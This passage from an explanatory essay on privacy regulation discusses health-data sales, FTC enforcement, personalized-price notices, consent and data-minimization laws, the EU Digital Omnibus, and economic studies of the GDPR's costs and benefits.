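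Ambrose would rather target misuse, for instance by outlawing accessories that block the glasses' recording light, as many states outlaw license plate covers that defeat toll cameras. Such a ban would help against secret filming but do little about face recognition, since a stranger who sees the light still cannot stop the glasses from identifying her.

### A ban on selling one's own health data

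Suppose the woman with the Bee wants to sell three years of heart readings and prescriptions to a data broker for $50. US medical privacy law generally forbids her hospital from selling her records without her authorization, but it does not stop her from selling her own copy. Should the law forbid that sale?

A person who sells her data to a broker may not know who will buy it next or what they will infer from it, so there is a good case for improving her choice without overruling it. The law could make the broker name its customers and the uses it allows, and could let her change her mind. Under Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023, a company that wants to sell a consumer's health data needs her signed authorization, which she can revoke and which expires after a year. These limits address Mill's worry about permanent commitments without preventing the sale.

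If she understands all this and still wants the $50, only paternalism or harm to others could justify a ban. Allen could say that the woman will need her medical privacy later, when she applies for a job or runs for office. But the woman may have weighed that already and may need the money now. A ban would also fall hardest on people for whom $50 matters, since wealthy people would be unlikely to accept the offer anyway.

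Harm to others is a more convincing reason to stop people from selling their health readings. If healthy people sell them to insurers, those who keep their readings private may look ill and pay more. Genetic data also reveal something about a seller's relatives, who receive none of the money. But these harms come mainly from what buyers do. A law that stopped insurers from using the readings to set prices would protect people who refuse to sell, while still letting others sell their data to a company that studies heart disease.

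A ban on sales alone would also leave her free to give the same data away. If the harm to her or her relatives comes from disclosure, a gift does as much damage as a sale. The reason for banning only sales must then be that money leads people to agree to things they would otherwise refuse, which is one reason most countries ban the sale of kidneys. But a kidney seller has to undergo surgery and can't grow the organ back. The woman keeps her data, and she risks much less if she can revoke the license and limit what buyers do.

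## Kinds of rule, and what they have been found to do

Short of banning the sale of health data, a legislature can punish brokers who lie, make them explain what they do, let people opt out, require consent first, or limit what companies may collect. The table gives one law for each option, starting with those that leave the most to individual choice.

| Kind of rule | Example | What it asks of the person | Position in late 2026 |
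|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing deception | Federal Trade Commission Act (US) | To rely on what the company says | In force since 1914, extended to consumer deception in 1938 |
| Disclosure | New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | To read a notice and decide whether to buy | In force since November 2025 |
| Opt-out | California Consumer Privacy Act | To say no | In force, with a new duty on browsers from January 2027 |
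| Opt-in | Consent under the GDPR | To say yes, if she wants to | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| Data minimization | Maryland Online Data Privacy Act | Nothing | In force since October 2025, covering data use since April 2026 |
| Ban on a use | Article 5 of the EU's AI Act | Nothing | In force since February 2025 |

### Broken promises and unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices. A company deceives its customers if what it says or leaves out would probably mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their decision. The FTC can enforce the ban on deception without deciding how much data companies should collect. It could act if Amazon secretly kept the audio it says Bee deletes, but it would have a much harder case if Amazon had never promised to delete the audio.

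In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings for years and failing to delete data when parents asked. Amazon disputed this but paid $25 million to settle. The FTC could seek a penalty because the case involved a specific rule on children's data. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deception. It could obtain a $5 billion penalty from Facebook because the company was already under a 2012 FTC order. A company with no such order may therefore risk little from the FTC the first time it misleads people, although states and customers can sue.

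The ban on unfair practices goes further, because a practice can be unfair even if the company discloses it. The FTC has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The second condition is close to premise 3 of the acceptance argument, that people could refuse at tolerable cost. A defender of the argument might therefore accept that condition, but the third makes officials weigh the injury against the benefits, which she would rather leave to customers.

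In summer 2026 the FTC began investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI had violated consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

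A subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding that a company broke the law. The privacy questions will depend largely on what the companies told their users. OpenAI, for example, discloses its training default, which makes a deception case harder even if many users never read the disclosure.

### Notices about personalized prices

Critics use the term "surveillance pricing" for using a customer's personal data to set the price she is charged. New York allows it, but shops that do it must print "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" beside the price. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. Retailers argued that the law violated their freedom of speech by making them publish a misleading warning. A federal judge dismissed their case in October 2025, and the law took effect the next month.

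The notice doesn't show which data the shop used or whether the price went up or down. Suppose a shop used to charge everyone $10, but now charges students $8 and everyone else $12. Both groups see the same notice. A student who finds it sinister may leave and pay $10 elsewhere, while a customer who is used to such notices may pay the $12 without checking.

Personalized pricing can lower prices for some customers and raise them for others. Dubé and colleagues say that documented examples are scarce. They cite a study of a digital human resources platform where personalized pricing would lower the price for more than 60 percent of customers, with the smallest businesses most likely to pay less. They also mention that the Princeton Review, a test preparation company, charged more in zip codes with many Asian residents. A law could help customers see whether they are paying more or less than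 others by requiring sellers to show their average price next to the personalized one.

### Opting out and opting in

Californians can tell a company to stop selling their data or sharing it for advertising across websites. They can turn on Global Privacy Control in their browser once, and companies covered by the law must treat its signal as a request to stop. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. From January 2027, browser makers must include such a setting.

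California also lets residents ask every registered data broker to delete their data in a single request, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. This makes refusing much easier, but only for people who have heard of the setting or the deletion page.

The GDPR sets stricter conditions for consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Pre-ticked boxes therefore do not count, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. But consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without asking if it has a good reason and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. A bank can look for signs of fraud on this ground, since fraudsters are unlikely to consent. A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires websites to ask about most cookies.

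### Limits that consent cannot lift

Maryland allows a company to collect only the personal data reasonably necessary to provide a product the customer has requested. For sensitive data, such as health information, collection must be strictly necessary, and a company can't sell the data even if the customer agrees. This only partly settles the question of the woman who wants to sell three years of heart readings. The law applies to companies, so an app that holds her readings can't sell them, but she could still give a copy to anyone she likes.

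Data minimization rules leave room for argument about what the customer requested. If a company describes its recorder as a "personal shopping companion", it can argue that recommendations based on conversations are part of the product. A regulator or judge then has to decide whether the customer requested that product or only a recorder. Maryland also gives people a right to opt out of targeted advertising, which suggests that its legislators expected the minimization rule to allow some of it.

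The EU's AI Act bans certain uses even with consent. Companies may not build face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

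A ban's scope depends heavily on its definitions. This ban stops a call center from using software that detects anger in its workers' voices. It doesn't cover software that detects angry words in a transcript, because text is not biometric data, even though the text may reveal the same anger. It also wouldn't cover Bee's mood reports, since they come from transcripts and a consumer chooses to receive them.

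The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act took effect in July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). Both negotiating drafts delayed the rules on high-risk AI and added a ban on "nudifiers", AI systems that make fake naked pictures of real people, according to a legal analysis published on Mondaq that spring. The ban is unrelated to consumer choice because the person pictured is not the customer.

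### The SECURE Data Act

Twenty-two US states have general privacy laws, but Congress has never passed one. House Republicans have proposed replacing the state laws with a national one, the SECURE Data Act, sponsored by John Joyce of Pennsylvania. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on June 3, 2026, and later news reports mention no vote.

Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes a bill that combines rules from the table. Companies would have to tell people what categories of data they collect, why, and what kinds of companies they share them with. People could correct or delete their data and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of profiling for decisions with legal effects. Sensitive data, such as a person's exact location, would require prior consent. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and individuals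 could not sue.

The bill also limits collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes the company has disclosed. Maryland's rule is similar but refers to the product the customer requested. If a recipe app announces in its privacy policy that it collects browsing histories to sell them, the bill would let it collect them until the user opts out, because the histories are necessary for that purpose. In Maryland, the app would have to explain why it needs a user's browsing history to provide a recipe. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the subcommittee that minimization works only if it limits what companies collect.

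Two Republicans also had doubts about consent. Kat Cammack of Florida said people should have to opt in before companies share their data. Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes", and asked what real consent would look like.

The bill would override state laws on the same matters. The committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, said that Maryland could no longer protect its residents from the sale of their sensitive data and that Californians would lose their one-step deletion request. Fitzgerald called the proposed standard "weaker than the weakest state law", according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (IANS, 2026).

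Even if she is right, people in the 28 states without a privacy law would gain rights they don't have now. Supporters' complaint about differing state requirements is also reasonable. Ashli Watts, who heads the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, said small businesses struggle to follow them, and a company with five employees can't easily keep a lawyer for each state. Congress could help people in the 28 states without weakening Maryland's protections by setting a minimum and letting states go beyond it. Businesses would still face many of the differences they dislike, so the disagreement is over how much businesses everywhere should spend on compliance so that some states can have stronger protection.

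### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In Europe the dispute is over an existing law, the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would loosen parts of the GDPR and other data laws. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

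Websites would still need consent for most cookies. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists six exemptions: sending a message, providing a service the user has asked for, keeping the service or device secure, counting a site's own visitors anonymously, measuring news media audiences under separate conditions, and measuring advertisements chosen only to fit the page. Visitors could refuse all other cookies with one click, and the site would then have to wait four months before asking again.

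The Commission had also wanted websites to obey a choice that people make once in their browser, but the Council deleted this requirement. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany and France had warned that the requirement could hurt the European economy. Business groups from several countries welcomed the deletion in an open letter, IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026). The deleted arrangement is the one that did best for users in the model by Farronato and colleagues. The exemptions should still remove some banners, but only from sites that do no other tracking.

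The Council's most contested proposal is a new article that would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the ground of legitimate interest, without needing consent. People could object to the use of their data. A special exception for AI would not let companies deliberately collect sensitive data, such as health information, but some could remain in the training material by accident. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

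The member states had changed their minds. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they still opposed such an article in April. In September the business groups complained that the latest draft mentioned legitimate interest only in its introductory remarks. They argued that courts and regulators in different countries would interpret it differently, and that small companies would face long, costly assessments before they could build anything. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister whose government chaired the negotiations, said in a statement that the whole package would cut compliance costs and make Europe more competitive.

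The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the article "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), the group argues that the law would automatically treat an AI company's interest as outweighing everyone else's. It points out that the article would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and chats and posts they wrote decades ago. The group expects the largest American companies to benefit most, since they hold the most data.

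Cornelißen, by contrast, thinks a company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people whose data it uses, because that test is part of what legitimate interest means. AI companies often rely on this ground already, though its legality has been in dispute. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after a German court declined to stop it. If Cornelißen is right, the article would do more to make a common practice safer for companies than to create a new one. Judges would probably have to decide which reading is correct.

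noyb's point about people who are not customers holds on either reading. The acceptance argument can't justify using a stranger's old posts, because she has accepted nothing. The case has to rest on a judgment like Posner's about magazine subscribers, that asking everyone would cost too much. Her right to object gives her an opt-out, but she first has to learn which companies are using her posts. noyb's prediction about large companies is less certain, because a startup could also use the article to train on whatever data it can get.

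The package has drawn criticism from several sides. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, with Germany complaining mainly about weak protection for trade secrets. Truth on the Market, a blog that favors free markets, objected to an earlier draft in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) because the draft left too much to regulators with a strict view of privacy.

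None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree on its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026), *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. They expected to reach a position in February 2027, but talks in Parliament paused in December 2026 because its largest group was divided, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation.

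### Advertising without tracking

Both sides in these disputes predict how privacy rules will affect companies. Economists have tested some of these predictions, mostly by studying European rules. Dubé and colleagues review this research in *Marketing Science* and argue that privacy laws have had unintended costs, especially for small businesses. They set aside the argument that privacy is a fundamental right.

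*Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011), by Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker, who also co-wrote the review, is the best-known early study. Between 2001 and 2008, an advertising research company randomly showed web users either a banner advertisement for a product or an unrelated one, then asked how likely they were to buy the product. The data covered 3.3 million people and 9,596 campaigns. European countries introduced limits on tracking during this period, so Goldfarb and Tucker compared how much the advertisements changed people's intentions to buy before and after the limits, in Europe and elsewhere.

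Advertisements became about 65 percent less effective in Europe relative to other countries. The drop was larger on general news sites than on specialized ones, which makes sense because a travel site can show hotel advertisements without knowing anything about its visitors, while an election story gives a news site little idea of what its readers might buy. Europeans who visited websites outside Europe responded to advertisements much as before, so the rules probably caused the drop, rather than a change in European taste.

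The study is old, and it measures what people said in a survey they might buy, not what they bought. It also shows a loss to advertisers and to the websites they pay. The effect on readers is less clear, because without the advertising some miss useful products and others avoid bad purchases.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent experiment, which used 70,000 advertising campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. It measured how many extra customers each campaign brought in with and without data from other websites and apps. Without that data, the median cost of winning one more customer rose from about $42 to $57. The typical small advertiser lost 25 customers per $1,000 spent, compared with 5 for the typical large one.

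Dubé and colleagues conclude that restrictions hurt small advertisers considerably more than large ones, but the proportional losses look similar. Small advertisers paid about $12.38 per extra customer, so $1,000 bought roughly 81 of them, and losing 25 is a drop of about 31 percent. Large advertisers paid about $71.06, so $1,000 bought roughly 14, and losing 5 is a drop of about 36 percent. A small business may still suffer more because it has fewer other ways to reach people.

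### Apps, investment and market concentration

The GDPR took effect in May 2018, and economists have studied it more than any other privacy law. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They calculate that in the long run this would reduce the value users get from apps by about a third.

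That last figure depends on how well developers can predict success. Suppose one new app in 100 becomes popular. If the law cuts the number of new apps from 1,000 to 500 and nobody can predict which will succeed, users lose five of the ten popular apps. If mostly the developers with the weakest ideas give up, users may lose only one. Janßen and colleagues find that success is hard to predict, which is why their estimate is so large. The estimate counts the loss of apps but not the value of any privacy people gain. Because nearly all apps were available in Europe, the researchers also had no good comparison group of unaffected apps.

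Investors also seem to have reacted. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared young technology companies in the EU and the United States. In an early version of the study, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the US after the GDPR took effect, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent.

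A comparison like this can exaggerate the worldwide loss. Suppose investors put $100 million into each region before the law, then move $10 million from Europe to America because of it. The gap between the regions is now $20 million, but Europe has lost only $10 million and total investment hasn't changed. The study also covers only a short period, when companies and investors were still working out what the law required.

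The GDPR may have strengthened the largest technology companies for a time. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers of more than 27,000 websites, such as advertising and analytics companies. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares.

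Suppose four suppliers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market. The sum of their squared shares, a measure of concentration, is 3,000. If websites drop the smallest supplier, the others have about 44, 33 and 22 percent, and the sum rises by 19 percent to about 3,580, even though no supplier has won a new customer. Google and Facebook gained share in a similar way, because websites were more likely to drop small suppliers. By the end of 2018, the overall changes had disappeared, except among advertising suppliers, the group regulators were watching most closely.

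Companies also kept less data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, used seven years of records from a large cloud computing company. EU businesses cut data storage by 26 percent and data processing by 15 percent compared with similar US businesses. The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20 percent rise in the cost of data.

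This is a cost to the businesses, but it is also what a data minimization rule is supposed to achieve. If companies delete a quarter of their records at random, a thief who breaks in finds a quarter less. How much safer people are depends on what the companies deleted, which can't be determined from storage use. Deleting a list of patients could protect people much more than deleting an old server log.

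Consent rules can make the people who accept tracking easier to follow. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied an online travel company and found that the GDPR reduced the number of consumers the company could observe by about 12.5 percent. The company could follow those who remained for about 8 percent longer. Before the law, many people protected their privacy by deleting their cookies, so they looked like new visitors each time they returned. Once they could refuse tracking, they disappeared from the data, and the company got a clearer picture of everyone else. Advertisers then valued the remaining consumers more, which offset part of the company's loss.

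There is less evidence on bans. In 2020, after a settlement with the FTC, YouTube stopped showing personalized advertisements on videos made for children. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *COPPAcalypse?* that channels for children then produced 13 percent less content and lost 22 percent of their views. YouTube also turned off comments and some other features on these videos, so the loss of advertising income may not explain the whole drop. Many parents would disagree with the channels about whether children were worse off for watching fewer videos.

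### Measured benefits

Acquisti complains that most such studies measure costs to businesses more easily than benefits to people. Prevented fraud leaves no record, so researchers have to look for places where fraud was less common than they would otherwise expect.

*Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) tests whether limiting tracking reduces fraud. Apple's tracking prompt, introduced in 2021, protected iPhone users but not Android users. If tracking helps criminals find victims, fraud should have fallen most where iPhones were most common. The paper compares financial fraud complaints across American zip codes and finds that where the share of iPhone users was 10 percent higher, complaints fell by an additional 3.21 percent after the change.

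People with iPhones tend to be richer, and the pandemic changed fraud in many ways around the same time, so zip codes with many iPhones could have differed for other reasons. Comparing each area with its own past removes fixed differences between areas but not changing ones. The study also concerns a company's rule, not a law. Even so, it suggests that limits on tracking can prevent harm that no user would connect with a consent screen, and that tracking can cost people money as well as embarrass them.

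Privacy rules can also lead people to use a service they would otherwise avoid. Miller and Tucker (2018), in *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing*, compared American states with different genetic privacy laws. People were more likely to have their cancer risk tested where the law gave them control over who else could see the results. They were less likely to take the test where the law only required that they be told about the privacy risks. Laws against genetic discrimination had no measurable effect.

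*The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) found a similar result for the networks through which hospitals and doctors exchange patients' records. Privacy rules alone tended to hold these networks back. But among states that gave the networks financial support, only those that also required patients' consent saw a clear increase in working networks. Dubé and colleagues cite this study as evidence that privacy rules may discourage health technology, but they leave out the increase in states that combined funding with consent requirements.

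These findings concern particular services and can't be added up into a total for the GDPR. They support a narrower conclusion, that the GDPR imposed real costs on app developers and young companies in its first years. Nobody has measured most of what people got in return, so a reader who sees only that the law reduced the value users got from apps by a third may assume that the benefits are small.

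### AI services in Europe

The main GDPR studies use data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For AI assistants, the most visible effect of European rules has been delay.

| Service | First US release | First EU release | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator said Google had not given it enough information |
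| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | The Irish regulator asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which is mainly a competition law |

Companies choose when to release a product, and they may blame regulation for delays that have other causes, such as preparing a service in more languages. How much users lose from a delay depends on what else they can use. Europeans had ChatGPT while they waited for Bard. A person who would have valued Bard at $20 a month and valued ChatGPT at $18 lost $2 a month, or about $8 over the delay. Someone who needed a feature found only in Bard lost more.

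Italy went further and blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, after its regulator objected to how OpenAI collected data and to the lack of an age check. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) uses the block as an experiment, comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools that get around internet restrictions rose at the same time, and many people probably used them to return to ChatGPT, so the recovery doesn't show that programmers can easily do without AI.

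ChatGPT returned to Italy after OpenAI added an age check there and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Google also gave users more information and control before it released Bard in the EU. Users gained something from both interventions, but no study has measured how many people used these options or how much they cared about them.

Supporters of the Digital Omnibus assume that uncertainty about the GDPR is holding back European AI. That is plausible, because a company that fears an expensive lawsuit over its training data may decide not to train a model. But European AI companies also have less money and fewer chips than their American rivals, and nobody has yet separated the effect of the law from the effects of these shortages.

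The Omnibus could provide better evidence on cookies than on AI. Its cookie rules would change a directive, which each country must write into its own law within 24 months, so researchers could compare countries that acted early with those that acted late. The AI article would change the GDPR and apply across the EU on the same day. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare Europe with the rest of the world, in a market that changes every few months.
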